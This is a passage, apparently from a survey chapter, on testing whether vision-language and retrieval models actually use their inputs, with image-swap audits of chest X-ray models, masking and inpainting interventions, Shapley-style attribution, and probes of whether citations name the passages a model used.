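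The researchers kept each question fixed and changed the image in eight ways. They made two swaps, blacked out part of the film in three different places, and ran three removals (no image, random noise and the cat). The swaps work as follows:

- Same-label swap: another patient's film with the same status for the finding. A film with fluid replaces a film with fluid.
- Opposite-label swap: another patient's film with the opposite status. A clear film replaces a film with fluid.

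The swap results cover only the 1,852 questions about whether a finding is present, because only those can have an opposite label. All the systems that take images received the same replacement films. Chance variation was small because the models always chose their most probable token. The question set happened to include 88 questions that appeared at least twice with identical input. Six systems answered all 88 consistently, Gemma answered 87 consistently, and DeepSeek-R1 answered 84 consistently.

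### Three rates from two swaps

The audit starts from the answers that a system got right on the original film and calculates three rates:

- The unrelated-image answer rate (UAR) is the percentage that stay the same under the same-label swap.
- The opposite-label flip rate (OFR) is the percentage that change under the opposite-label swap.
- The swap specificity premium (SSP) is the difference between how often answers change when the label changes and how often they change when it doesn't:

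$$SSP = OFR - (100 - UAR)$$

The same-label swap is the control. For Gemma, 53.6% of correct answers changed under the opposite-label swap and 22.3% (100 − 77.7) changed under the same-label swap, a difference of 31.3 points. The published SSP is 30.9 because Lotfinia and colleagues calculate it only from the 1,180 questions that Gemma answered under both swaps, while they had 1,189 answers for UAR and 1,200 for OFR.

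LLaVA-Med answered "Yes" to everything, so none of its answers changed and its SSP is 0 − (100 − 100) = 0. Mistral changed 15.0% of its correct answers under the opposite-label swap and 100 − 86.4 = 13.6% under the same-label swap. Its SSP is 1.4, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.0 to 3.9.

| System | Input | UAR | OFR | SSP | Category |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAD-DINO | image only | 82.3 | 59.5 | 41.8 | uses image |
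| Gemma-4-26B | both | 77.7 | 53.6 | 30.9 | uses image |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | both | 76.1 | 53.5 | 29.6 | uses image |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | both | 74.3 | 48.4 | 22.7 | uses image |
| Mistral-Small-4-119B | both | 86.4 | 15.0 | 1.4 | unstable |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | both | 100 | 0 | 0 | ignores image |
| MedGemma-27B-text | text only | 100 | 0 | 0 | ignores image |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | text only | 100 | 0 | 0 | ignores image |

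A system is labeled "uses the image" if the whole confidence interval for its SSP is above zero, "ignores the image" if no correct answer changes under either swap, and "unstable" otherwise. The researchers fixed this rule before they ran the opposite-label swap. The label "unstable" fits Mistral poorly, because Mistral kept more of its answers than any system labeled "uses the image" and said "No" to more than 90% of the questions. The researchers ran a compressed 4-bit version of Mistral, so the result may not hold for the full model.

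### What the premium measures

SSP is a standard measure of a diagnostic test. Sensitivity is the share of films with a finding that get a "Yes", and specificity is the share of films without it that get a "No".

Suppose a model answered $n$ questions correctly on the original films. Each question has one replacement film with the finding and one without, so there are $n$ replacements of each kind. Keeping the answer is correct on a same-label replacement, and changing it is correct on an opposite-label replacement. With the rates written as fractions, the model therefore gets $n \cdot UAR + n \cdot OFR$ replacements right. Sorting those same correct answers by whether the film shows the finding gives $n \cdot \text{sensitivity} + n \cdot \text{specificity}$. The two totals are equal, so

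$$SSP = OFR + UAR - 1 = \text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1$$

Statisticians call this Youden's index. A model that always answers "Yes" has a sensitivity of 1 and a specificity of 0, and a model that always answers "No" has the reverse, so both score zero. A model that ignores the image also scores zero, even if its answer varies from question to question, because it gets exactly one of each question's two replacements right. Gemma's 30.9 means it was right on about 65% of its replacement films, compared with 50% for guessing.

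Plain accuracy after a swap doesn't have this protection. Of the 1,852 original films, 1,102 showed the finding, so always answering "No" after swapping in films with the opposite label would be right 59.5% of the time. Over all questions, Mistral was right on 59.6% of these replacements, almost the same as the weakest system that uses the image (59.9%).

### Match and discrimination

Lewis required that experiences match the scenes that cause them, and that scenes from different subclasses cause different experiences. Here, films with a finding form one subclass and films without it form another. OFR is close to the second requirement, since it measures whether the answer differs between the subclasses. UAR covers part of the first, because the answer should still fit when another film from the same subclass replaces the original.

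Neither UAR nor OFR is enough alone. LLaVA-Med has a perfect UAR. A model that changed its answer at every swap would have a perfect OFR but zero UAR and SSP. The requirements also overlap on a yes/no question, because a model can't answer correctly for both kinds of film without giving different answers.

Lewis's condition applies to a single occasion, so it matters how many individual answers passed both swaps. SSP equals the share that passed both minus the share that failed both, so at least 30.9% of Gemma's correct answers must have passed both. Its OFR limits that share to about 54%. Lewis also had in mind a large class of alternatives, not just two replacement films.

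### What the other conditions add

Ranking the systems by accuracy alone would have been misleading. MedGemma-27B-text, the control that saw no images, scored 55.3% on the full question set, ahead of LLaVA-Med (47.9%) and Mistral (46.6%). On the 452 questions where the correct answer is always "Yes", it scored 91.8% and beat Gemma by 4.5 points. These scores exclude questions that a system declined to answer. Counting those as wrong lowers the control's score to 49.8%, which is still ahead of LLaVA-Med and Mistral but below the 52.0% that answering "No" to every question would score.

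The image helped the models that use it. On the 1,976 questions that need the image, the average of sensitivity and specificity was 63.4% for Gemma, 61.0% for Qwen, 57.4% for MedGemma-1.5 and 53.0% for the text-only control. But on the questions about report sentences, Gemma and Qwen were no better than the control by this measure. A model in the "uses image" category for one kind of question may therefore not use the image for another.

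The results of the removals again depended on the variant. With no image, Gemma declined every question about a finding, while Qwen kept 64.3% of its correct answers. Qwen changed nearly half its correct answers when the label changed, so the 64.3% figure alone could lead a tester to underestimate how much Qwen relies on the film.

For the 452 films with boxes, the researchers covered the marked region with a black rectangle. This changed 33.5% of MedGemma-1.5's correct answers, 29.8% of Gemma's, 17.5% of Qwen's and 6.3% of RAD-DINO's. A rectangle of the same size elsewhere, usually at the mirror-image position, changed fewer answers. The difference ranged from 3.5 percentage points for RAD-DINO to 19.8 for Gemma. These figures are hard to interpret because evidence often extends beyond the box. Two radiologists checked 120 boxes. One judged that only 58 covered the main location of the finding,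 and the other judged that only 47 did.

Two radiologists also read the covered films, with instructions to use the rest of the image if the rectangle hid what they needed. Of their correct answers, one changed 38.4% and the other changed 13.3%. The three vision-language models that use the image changed 20.5% to 27.7% on the same set. A low rate of changed answers is therefore compatible with careful reading.

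On 200 uncovered films, half with the finding, the two radiologists scored 86.0% and 82.0%, and the systems scored 50.0% to 73.0%. The radiologists saw the films at a higher resolution, which may explain part of the gap. On the scale of sensitivity plus specificity minus 100, the radiologists scored 72 and 64, and the best system scored 46. The radiologists' scores help interpret the SSP figures, because software had extracted the labels from written reports and even experts didn't always agree with them. On 80 films that all showed the finding, all three radiologists in the study scored between 58.8% and 81.3%, while LLaVA-Med scored 100% by answering "Yes" every time.

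The researchers repeated the swaps on 1,380 questions from CheXpert, a collection from another hospital. Every system fell into the same category as before, though this result was guaranteed for the text-only controls. SSP was 26.3 to 51.5 for the systems that use the image and 0.8 for Mistral.

They didn't repeat the swaps with other prompt wordings, and wording can matter a lot. When they dropped the instruction to answer in a single word, LLaVA-Med mostly returned nothing. The few "No" answers their software recorded came from sentences such as "The chest No. is a reference number".

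### Depending on the wrong feature

A positive SSP shows that the model's answers depend on something in the image that correlates with the label, which may not be the finding itself. Lotfinia and colleagues matched the replacement films only on the label, so the patient, scanner, X-ray angle, other diseases and medical devices could all differ.

Chest drains are the best-known example. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a drain, a tube that lets the air out, so a model that has learned this association can use the drain on a film to predict a collapsed lung. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier classifier whose AUROC was 0.940 on films with drains and 0.770 on films without. AUROC is the chance that a model ranks a random film with the disease above a random film without it, so 0.5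 is guessing. Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues found a much smaller gap (0.840 against 0.812) when they trained simple classifiers on the image encoder of MedCLIP, a medical vision-language model.

Their counts let us estimate how a model that only detects drains would score in a swap test. In their test set, the labels record a drain in 1,692 of the 2,665 films with a collapsed lung (63.5%) and in 10,494 of the 22,931 films without one (45.8%). A model that answered "Yes" whenever it saw a drain would therefore have a sensitivity of 63.5%, a specificity of 54.2% and an expected SSP of 17.7. With a few hundred questions, that score would put it in the "uses image" category, even though it ignored the lungs. The exact figure is uncertain because Pedersen and colleagues inspected five films labelled as having no drain and found drains in three of them.

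Other devices can act in the same way. *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (2026) reports that when a model sorted chest X-rays into normal and abnormal, one of the concepts it relied on most was "wiring", which responded to pacemaker wires and heart-monitor leads. These devices show that a doctor already suspected illness. Such a model could do well on a hospital's existing records but fail on a patient nobody has treated yet.

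RAD-DINO had the highest SSP in the audit, but covering the marked region hardly affected the model. These results are consistent with either a shortcut or a classifier that uses genuine signs spread across the whole film, and the audit can't distinguish between the two.

A tester can reduce the problem by matching the replacements more closely to the originals. When Lotfinia and colleagues kept only the 680 questions whose replacements had the same viewing angle as the original, SSP for the systems that use the image fell from 22.7–41.8 to 16.1–33.5. The angle matters because hospitals often X-ray the sickest patients in bed with a portable machine, from front to back. Some of the fall may instead come from the smaller set having a different mix of findings.

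*Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?* uses the image-matching network CLIP to replace each image with the most similar one that has a different answer. Across four small open models, this swap lowered accuracy by at most 6.5 points on medical benchmarks, against 48 to 61 points on general ones. The models may have ignored the medical images, or they may have failed to distinguish two very similar ones. The selection method also has a problem, because it compares the answers attached to the two images in the data set, and these may belong to different questions. If one image is labeled "yes" for fluid and its replacement is labeled "no" for a fracture, both could show fluid, and a model that still answered "yes" would be right.

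If a shortcut is known, the tester can separate it from the feature the model should use. For drains, this takes films of collapsed and healthy lungs, each with and without a drain. If a model still outputs "Yes" when a film of a healthy lung with a drain replaces one of a collapsed lung with a drain, it is probably relying on the drain. But this works only for shortcuts that somebody has thought of and labelled. *RoentMod* (2025) instead edits the X-ray itself, so that the patient and the rest of the film can stay the same.

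### From a rate to a single answer

UAR and OFR include only questions that a system first got right, so they count some lucky guesses and use a different set of questions for each system, ranging in size from 731 for DeepSeek-R1 to 1,337 for RAD-DINO. A model that always reversed "Yes" and "No" would have no correct answers to include, even if its answers depended entirely on the film.

Lotfinia and colleagues therefore also report changes over all answers, right or wrong. The systems that use the image changed between 26.1% and 31.4% of their answers when the label stayed the same, and between 38.1% and 45.1% when it was reversed. The gap is narrower than SSP would suggest, which is expected because a model that answers wrongly for the original film and correctly for the replacement changes its answer under the same-label swap and keeps it under the opposite-label swap.

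The averages also combine very different rates for different findings. When the label changed, the systems that use the image changed 66.7% to 91.6% of their correct answers about pneumonia and consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material). For atelectasis, a partial collapse of lung tissue, three of the four systems changed only 2.3% to 5.7%.

Gemma's OFR of 53.6% is not the probability that a particular "Yes" given to a doctor came from the film. That answer might have stayed the same after the opposite-label swap because the replacement showed a different disease that looks similar, or changed because the angle was different. Testing a single answer would take many replacement films for the same question, each differing from the original as little as possible apart from the finding. The model's confidence can't replace this test, since Qwen's confidence still averaged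 82.3% on the correct answers that changed when the researchers covered the marked region, compared with 93.5% on those that didn't.

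## Altering one part of the input

A swap test may not distinguish a model that looks at the lungs from one that looks for a chest drain. To tell them apart, a tester changes one part of the film and leaves the rest alone:

1. Locate the part that should matter, using an expert's annotation or detection software.
2. Cover that part, or replace it with something that makes a different answer correct.
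3. Make an equal change somewhere that shouldn't matter.
4. Run the model on the original and both edited versions, and compare the outputs.

If $m$ is the decision margin in favour of "Yes", the effect of the part itself is $m(\text{edited elsewhere}) - m(\text{edited here})$. Lotfinia and colleagues used this design in their radiograph audit, with black rectangles as the edits.

### Covering and replacing the object

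*Seeing without Looking* tests such changes on seven open models, mainly using 300 questions from the POPE benchmark. Each question is about whether a photograph contains a particular object, and in about half of them the object is absent.

The researchers first deleted 75% of the visual tokens at random, just before the language model received them. Qwen3-VL-4B and LLaVA-1.5-7B lost only about 3 points of accuracy. The vision encoder had already mixed information between patches, as the paper acknowledges, so the surviving tokens may have carried information about the deleted ones. The small loss therefore doesn't show that three-quarters of each photograph was unnecessary. When the researchers instead blacked out three-quarters of the photograph, both models lost 18 points. Even that figure makes the models look more robust than they are, because a model that answers "No" whenever it can't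 find the object still scores about 50%.

The more informative edits changed only the object named in the question. Software located and outlined the object. The researchers then covered its exact pixels in black (the mask), covered the whole rectangle around it (the box), or had Gemini-3 replace it with a different object. After a replacement, the right answer is always "No".

| Share of "Yes" answers | Original | Mask | Box | Replaced |
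|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 99% | 94% | 84% | 34% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 96% | 90% | 74% | 35% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 97% | 87% | 71% | 63% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 96% | 83% | 59% | 50% |
| InternVL3-8B | 97% | 80% | 57% | 37% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 93% | 75% | 44% | 27% |
| Molmo-7B | 94% | 67% | 46% | not tested |

Most "Yes" answers stayed "Yes" after the mask was applied. With 117 replaced photographs, the figures in the last column have a margin of error of 8 or 9 points, but all are far above zero. The mask had a larger effect on another benchmark, MME, where it lowered the share of "Yes" answers from 74–85% to 48–65%.

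Most answers stayed the same, but the models' support for them fell sharply. On average, the decision margin fell from 4.56 with the original photograph to 2.20 with the mask, 1.14 with the box and 1.05 after a replacement. The mask lowered the odds of a typical "Yes" from about 96:1 to 9:1. The margin fell in 86% of the masked cases, so the models did respond to the object. However, the study's object edits didn't include an equal black patch elsewhere in the picture, so some of the fall may come from damage to the picture rather than the loss of the object.

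### Why a "Yes" survives

Four things could keep the answer in place, and each calls for a different intervention.

| Explanation | Intervention | Result if the explanation is right |
|---|---|---|
| Redundancy: the same information is also elsewhere in the input | Remove every part that shows the object, working on the image and not the tokens | "Yes" disappears |
| Silhouette: a black chair shape still looks like a chair | Cover the object with a patch of another shape, or fill the hole with background | "Yes" disappears |
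| Scene context: a desk and keyboard suggest a mouse | Erase the object, then ask about it and about an absent object that doesn't suit the scene | "Yes" only for the object that suits the scene |
| Prior: the question's wording suggests "Yes" | Remove the whole image | "Yes" remains |

The results above count against some of these explanations. Without an image, the average margin was −0.14, so the wording alone gave almost no support to "Yes", although a model's behaviour without an image is an imperfect guide to its behaviour with one. Scene context can't be the whole explanation either, because the mask and the replacement leave the same surroundings, yet Qwen3-VL-32B answered "Yes" 90% of the time with the mask and 35% after a replacement. The model may have recognised the silhouette, or it may have sensibly guessed that the object was hidden behind the black patch. The box doesn't show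 which, because it removes the silhouette and the nearest surroundings together.

Mohammad and Younis (2026), in *Shift-Reliance Alignment*, isolated the effect of scene context more cleanly. They erased every instance of an object from each of 100 photographs and filled the holes with plausible background using inpainting software. They then asked models whether the edited picture contained the erased object and whether it contained an unrelated object that was also absent. Because both questions are about the same picture, a general tendency to say "Yes" largely cancels out. Across 30 models, the error rate was on average 27.4 percentage points higher for the erased object. An object detector still found the object in 20 of the 100 edited pictures, perhaps because of a leftover shadow. Without those pictures, the difference was 22.8 points.

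### The objection from unnatural inputs

Blacking out a chair in a photo leaves a chair-shaped hole, which few training images contain. If the model's output then changes, it may be because the hole is unusual and not because the chair is missing. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) gives an example with a brain scan. An image classifier correctly labelled the scan "tumor", but switched to "healthy" when black patches covered irrelevant areas and left the tumor visible. A tester who took this result at face value would conclude that the irrelevant areas were the evidence for "tumor". Because the patches themselves push the classifier towards "healthy", they would also exaggerate the effect of covering the tumor.

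Inpainting avoids the black patch, but it can leave traces or add new content. *Mask Consistency Regularization in Object Removal* (2025) reports that earlier tools often added new objects or rebuilt the original one from the shape of the hole, so someone has to check the edited images. *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses object erasure as a filter to find photographs in which a model still "detects" the erased object from context alone.

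An image editor can go further than erasing the evidence and change the picture so that a different answer becomes true. The tester then knows which answer to expect. In *Distill the Visual Evidence, Not Just the Answer* (2026), the editor succeeded on 4,396 of 5,079 attempts, which took about 17 hours and cost about 643 yuan. Checking the edits is a greater burden than paying for them. In *V-SEAM*, Wang, Hu and Jiang (2025) inspected their edits by hand and discarded the roughly 10% that had failed or had altered something else. *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* (2026) automates part of this check by requiring enough change inside the target region and very little outside it. This catches stray changes to the background, but not a wrong object inserted in the target region.

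Discarding edits also changes the sample, since large, isolated objects are probably easier to edit. A tester shouldn't discard cases based on the model's answer, either. Wang and colleagues kept only questions that the model answered correctly before the edit and incorrectly after it. That suited their purpose of finding the internal components responsible, but it would invalidate any estimate of how often models depend on the evidence.

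Retraining the model on masked images makes the masks familiar to it, but this is expensive, impossible with most commercial models, and means testing a different model from the one in use. It may also be unnecessary for some models. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) found that retraining mattered for convolutional networks, an older design that processes the whole pixel grid, but not for vision transformers, which can drop the tokens of the missing patches. For convolutional networks, *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Balasubramanian and Feizi, 2022) argues that training on altered images isn't enough to stop a model from relying on the mask's shape.

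Sridhar and colleagues propose a repair that takes less compute. They leave the model unchanged and train a small linear correction on its output scores. They train the correction to restore the model's original prediction from masked inputs, including inputs where the mask hid the real evidence, so it could remove part of the effect that a tester wants to measure.

The most direct way to measure how much an edit's oddness affects the output is to make a matched sham edit. Mohammad and Younis inpainted object-sized areas of empty background, which moved the log-odds of "Yes" by 0.32 to 0.41. Erasing the object moved them by 2.8 to 3.8, but by only 0.17 to 0.26 when the question was "indoors?". Sham edits require only extra runs, but the match is never exact, because an empty patch of wall is easier to inpaint than a gap in a crowded table. Mohammad and Younis also ran this check on only two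 small models.

There is further evidence that the edits measure more than how models react to odd pictures. Models that relied more on context in the edited pictures also tended to report absent objects more often in ordinary, unedited photographs, with a rank correlation of 0.78 across 18 models.

### Whether the effect reaches the right answer

Evidence can affect a model's output and still push it towards the wrong answer. *Visual Evidence Under Cross-Examination* (2026) tests for this in systems that receive visual evidence, such as an enlarged crop, along with the full image. In its example, a boy holds a blue umbrella and a woman holds a red one. If the question is about the boy's umbrella, a crop of it should make "blue" more probable, and a crop of the woman's umbrella should have no effect. If the question changes to the woman's umbrella, the crop of her umbrella should make "red"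 more probable.

The researchers built a benchmark of 28,000 multiple-choice questions and ran the full set of interventions on 960 of them. They measured three properties:

- Utility: how much valid evidence raises the log-probability of the correct answer.
- Specificity: how little the probabilities move when the evidence is irrelevant or concerns the wrong object.
- Ownership: whether the effect moves to the newly supported answer when the question and evidence change.

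Ownership has two scores, transfer and leakage, each of which divides a later rise in probability by the original rise. Suppose the boy's crop raises "blue" by 30 points. After the change to the woman's umbrella, "red" is 15 points above its original level and "blue" is still 3 points above. The transfer is 15/30 = 0.5 and the leakage is 3/30 = 0.1. An ideal system would score 1 on transfer and 0 on leakage. Ownership is close to Lewis's match requirement, since the output has to change to the answer that fits the new evidence.

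Accuracy was a poor guide to ownership. The researchers gave the same evidence to several components that combine it with Qwen2.5-VL-7B's answers. A component that could combine the evidence in any way reached 84.58% accuracy, but it mostly kept supporting the old answer, with a transfer of only 0.072 and a leakage of 0.657. The researchers' own component, RIVET, records which object each observation concerns. It reached 83.33% accuracy, or 12 fewer correct answers, with a transfer of 0.651 and a leakage of 0.205.

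Supplying correct readings of the crops raised the first component's transfer only to 0.101, so misreading wasn't the main problem. The researchers also shuffled RIVET's record of which observation belonged to which object. Transfer fell from 0.651 to 0.296, while accuracy on the full test set fell only from 71.30% to 70.96%.

The ownership test changes the question and the evidence together but keeps the original baseline, so the new question alone could cause some of the shift. Another test therefore fixed the question and varied only the evidence. With RIVET, relevant evidence raised the log-probability of the supported answer by 0.229, and evidence about the wrong object or role raised it by 0.022. With a similar component that lacked RIVET's way of matching evidence to each answer, the increases were 0.225 and 0.063. All these measures need a fixed list of answers and annotations of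 what each piece of evidence supports, which an open-ended radiology report wouldn't provide.

### Dividing the credit among many parts

Testing every combination of parts is rarely practical, and removing one at a time can miss backups, as with the two bridge documents. Shapley values, which come from the theory of cooperative games, average a part's contribution over every order in which the parts could be added. Let $v(S)$ be the output measure when only the parts in $S$ are present, and $n$ the number of parts. The credit for part $i$ is

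$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

The credits always add up to the difference between having all the parts and having none.

In an invented example, a prompt contains the region of an X-ray that shows fluid, the rest of the X-ray, and a referral note that mentions fluid. The table shows how much the margin for "Yes" rises compared with a prompt that has none of these parts. The last column adds up the Shapley credits of the parts present.

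| Parts present | Rise in margin | Sum of credits |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 |
| fluid region | 2 | 2 |
| rest of film | 0 | 1 |
| note | 2 | 1 |
| fluid region, rest of film | 4 | 3 |
| fluid region, note | 2 | 3 |
| rest of film, note | 2 | 2 |
| all three | 4 | 4 |

Removing one part at a time from the full prompt gives effects of 2 for the fluid region, 2 for the rest of the film and 0 for the note. Their Shapley credits are 2, 1 and 1. The note's credit is 1 because it adds 2 in the three orders where it comes before the fluid region and nothing in the other three. A backup can therefore receive credit without affecting the answer to the full prompt, because the average includes incomplete prompts that no doctor sent.

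Context-ablation regression estimates similar credits from a sample of combinations. *ContextCite* does this for text:

1. Remove a random selection of sentences from the context, and repeat this many times.
2. Each time, record the log-odds that the model would produce its original response.
3. Fit a linear model that predicts the log-odds from which sentences were present.
4. Use each sentence's weight as its score.

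An ordinary regression on all eight rows of the example gives weights of 2, 1 and 1, the same as the Shapley values. Its predictions, the sums in the last column, are wrong by 1 in four rows because a linear model can't represent a note that matters only when the fluid region is missing. The example shows that when sources interact, ContextCite's weights can differ from the effects of removing one source at a time, although *AttriBoT* (2024) describes ContextCite as approximating those effects.

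ContextCite needed only 32 random removals for one context of 98 sentences. It uses LASSO, a form of regression that pushes most weights to zero. This works when the output depends mainly on a few sentences, but it would be less reliable for a summary that draws a little from every part of the context.

Images take more computation. Mesa-Cucalon, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?*, divided the credit among image regions and the words of the question, measuring how far each moved the model towards the answer it would give from text alone. A stable estimate took 1,500 runs per question. They then trained a second network to predict the credits from two runs of the model, and the resulting bias scores correlated at about 0.99 with the full method's. Treating the image as one part and the question as another takes only four runs. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) uses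 this kind of two-way split to balance its scores for image and text.

Mesa-Cucalon and colleagues combined the credits into a score for reliance on the prior. On pictures that contradict common sense, a wrong answer from one of their nine models had a higher score than a right answer 83.5% of the time. For Qwen3-VL-8B on POPE, where the prior is often right, the figure was 63.1%, not far above the 50% expected by chance. The score also comes from runs with most of the image hidden, so the objection that the inputs are unnatural applies to it at least as strongly as to a single black patch.

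## Testing whether a citation names the source that was used

Answers from retrieval systems usually include citations. The software numbers the passages in the prompt, and the model writes a passage's number in brackets after each statement. But the model generates that number like any other token, and nothing in the software ensures that it matches the passage the model used. A tester therefore has to treat the statement and the citation as separate outputs and find out what each depends on.

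A model may produce a statement from memory and then cite a passage that fits. Wallat and colleagues call this post-rationalization. Some systems do this by design, writing the whole answer before searching for supporting documents. Others have the model write the answer and its citations together, so a citation can name the source the model used but doesn't have to.

### What makes a citation faithful

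Wallat and colleagues define a faithful citation by three conditions. If the model receives a set of documents $A$ and cites document $a$ for statement $s$, the citation is faithful if

1. $a$ is in $A$,
2. $a$ supports $s$, and
3. $a$ causally affected $s$.

Other researchers use the term more loosely. *Beyond Single-shot Writing* (2026), which presents a benchmark for research agents, defines "citation faithfulness" as the share of cited claims that their sources support. This definition doesn't consider whether the source caused the model to make the claim.

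Four tests follow from the definition:

- Presence: check that the model received the cited document.
- Support: have a person, or a classifier trained to judge whether one text implies another, compare the statement with the document.
- Alteration: change the relevant fact in the cited document. The model should then give a different statement, or reach the same one another way, for instance from another document or from memory.
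- Addition: add irrelevant documents. If the answer stays the same, the citation should too.

An unchanged answer in the alteration test doesn't prove that the citation was unfaithful, because the model may have taken the fact from another source once the cited one was altered. As with the two documents about the bridge, the tester also has to account for every other source of the same fact.

### The planting probe

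Wallat and colleagues based an experiment on the addition test. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, who later reproduced it, give an example from the open model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct:

1. They asked who plays the Joker in "Batman: The Dark Knight". The model answered "Heath Ledger" and cited passage 1, an article about Ledger that mentions the role.
2. They took four words from the model's answer, "Heath Ledger plays the", and added them to the end of passage 4. This was a plot summary of a Batman television episode that mentioned neither Ledger nor the film. Passage 1 stayed in the prompt.
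3. They asked again. The model gave the same answer but cited passage 4.

In the original experiment, Wallat and colleagues used Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to answer with citations. When they planted a phrase in an unrelated document, the model cited that document for the phrase in 12% of cases (116 of 936). The rate was 57% for documents the model had classified as relevant but not cited, and 55% for documents it had cited for something else. These percentages cover only the answers that repeated the planted phrase, which were 63% to 70% of the total.

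### A reproduction with a control

Wallat and colleagues didn't report how often the model cited the same documents with nothing planted. Khan and Bhuyan added this control and defined the attributable rate as

$$\text{Attr} = P(\text{cites the passage} \mid \text{planted}) - P(\text{cites the passage} \mid \text{control})$$

The researchers gave each model five passages per question and required exactly one citation per sentence. From each cited sentence in the answer, they took the four consecutive words with the most letters and planted them in a passage. After the model answered again, they found the sentence in the new answer most similar to the original and checked whether it cited the altered passage.

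In the main version, they planted the words in a retrieved passage that the answer hadn't cited. They didn't need to run the control for this version, because removing the words restores the original prompt exactly, and models that always choose their most probable token would give the original answer again. That answer didn't cite the passage, so the control rate is zero. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries with answers in Wikipedia, the citation moved for 52 of 371 claims, an attributable rate of 14.0%.

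Khan and Bhuyan also tested whether training a model to find right answers makes its citations more faithful. They compared Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with three search agents that other groups had built from it through reinforcement learning, which rewarded the model when an automatic checker confirmed its final answer.

| Attributable rate | Base model | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
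| Natural Questions | 14.0% | 12.8% | 14.1% | 14.7% |
| QAMPARI | 9.1% | 13.4% | 7.5% | 12.2% |
| HAGRID | 14.8% | 13.8% | 13.6% | 18.6% |
| RAGTruth | 2.9% | 4.1% | 3.6% | 5.9% |

None of the agents was significantly better than the base model on any data set. R-Search was 3.0 points worse on RAGTruth, a significant difference in the main analysis but not in two variants of it. The lack of improvement is unsurprising, since the reward never checks citations. But a modest benefit remains possible, since the 95% confidence interval for Search-R1 on Natural Questions runs from 6.9 points better to 4.2 points worse. The agents also had to answer at once from passages they hadn't chosen, whereas they normally run their own searches over several turns. Search-R1 declined to answer 52% of the QAMPARI questions, compared with 37% for the base model.

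The control mattered most when Khan and Bhuyan planted words in a passage that the model had already cited for a different sentence. On Natural Questions, the base model cited the altered passage somewhere in its answer in 58 of 69 cases (84.1%). Without the planted words, it cited the same passage in all 69, because the researchers had selected passages that it already cited. The rate attributable to the planted words is therefore 84.1 − 100 = −15.9 points, so the 84.1% is not evidence of post-rationalization. When the researchers counted only citations attached to the sentence that supplied the planted words, the model cited the passage in 9 of 69 cases, against 0 in the control.

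This correction doesn't necessarily explain the 55% that Wallat and colleagues found for such documents, since they too looked for citations attached to the planted phrase. Part of the gap may come from different citation rules. Command R+ can attach several citations to one phrase, so it could cite both the original document and the doctored one, while Khan and Bhuyan's models had to drop the original citation to cite the doctored document.

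Their control shows that the edit moved the citation, but not that the claim's own words did, because the researchers didn't test adding four unrelated words to the same passage. One result suggests that this would have had little effect. When they replaced an uncited passage with one from a different question and planted nothing in it, the models cited the new passage in only 17 of 7,625 cases. But those passages were off-topic, so the models were already less likely to cite them.

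### What a moved citation shows

After the edit, the television summary mentions the Joker and ends with "Heath Ledger plays the". A model told to answer only from the passages could reasonably cite it. Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge this reading and say they haven't checked by hand how often it applies. The model may have taken Ledger's name from passage 4 in the second run, in which case the new citation would be faithful. A tester could find out by changing the actor's name in one of the two passages at a time and seeing which change alters the answer.

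A moved citation shows that the citation follows wording. This makes the citation weaker evidence of the answer's source, because a model that places citations by matching words could have cited passage 1 whether it got Ledger's name from there or from memory. But the move doesn't show that the original answer ignored passage 1. The table gives the expected result for three kinds of model, assuming that memory doesn't serve as a backup for the passages.

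| Source of the answer | What determines the citation | After planting the words elsewhere | After altering the fact in the passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| passage 1 | the source of the answer | citation stays | answer changes |
| passage 1 | matching words | citation can move | answer changes |
| memory | matching words | citation can move | answer stays |

The model in the middle row meets Wallat and colleagues' definition because passage 1 supports the statement and caused it. The planting probe can still flag the model's citation as unfaithful. The citation is correct by luck, much like the experience in one of Lewis's veridical hallucinations.

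The citations that don't change aren't necessarily faithful either. The Ledger article contains the actor's name, the role and the film, so a model that only matched words would often cite it over a passage with four planted words. The 14.0% is therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit on the share of answers that came from memory.

### Altering the fact

Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, tested the source of the answer directly:

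1. Find a number, such as a date, that appears in both the answer and the retrieved passages but not in the question.
2. Replace it with a false number in every passage, including the titles.
3. Ask the question again.
4. If the answer gives the false number, label the claim "contextual". If it repeats the original number, label it "parametric", meaning that it came from memory. If it gives neither, discard the case.

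When the passages dated the first iPhone to 1967, Qwen2.5-7B answered 1967 and cited them. When they dated the film "Smokey and the Bandit" to 1952, it answered with the true year, 1977, but still cited three passages.

Among five sizes of Qwen2.5, the smallest model had the lowest share of parametric claims (1.2%) and the largest, with 14 billion parameters, had the highest (13.3%). The share in Llama-3.1-8B was 15.7%. In the four models above 1.5 billion parameters, 89% to 100% of parametric claims carried a citation, about the same share as for contextual claims. The researchers had removed the true number from every passage, so none of these citations could point to a passage that contained it.

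An earlier version of the test left the titles unedited, so a model could read the true year in a title such as "2016 Summer Olympics". This inflated the rate for Qwen2.5-7B from 8.2% to 18.7%.

The rate also depends on how far the false date is from the true one. For Qwen2.5-7B, it was 4.6% with dates 2 to 5 years from the truth and 16.3% with dates 120 to 200 years away. So the test partly measures how readily a model rejects implausible evidence, which is often good judgement. In about a quarter of its cases, the 14-billion-parameter model gave the false number but objected that the source looked wrong. Abbas and colleagues count these cases as contextual, and leaving them out would raise that model's rate from 13.3% to 20.0%.

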